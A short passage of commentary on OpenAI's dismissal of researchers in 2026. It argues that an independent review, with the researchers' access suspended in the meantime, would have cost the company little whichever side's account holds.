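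These steps would not necessarily have saved anyone's job in 2026. If OpenAI's undisclosed evidence is as serious as it says, an independent reviewer would probably have confirmed the dismissals a few weeks later. If the researchers' letter is complete, the likely results were a repaired email account, clearer rules for dealing with METR, and perhaps a warning about Signal. In either case, the delay would have done OpenAI little harm, as long as it had suspended the researchers' access during the review.
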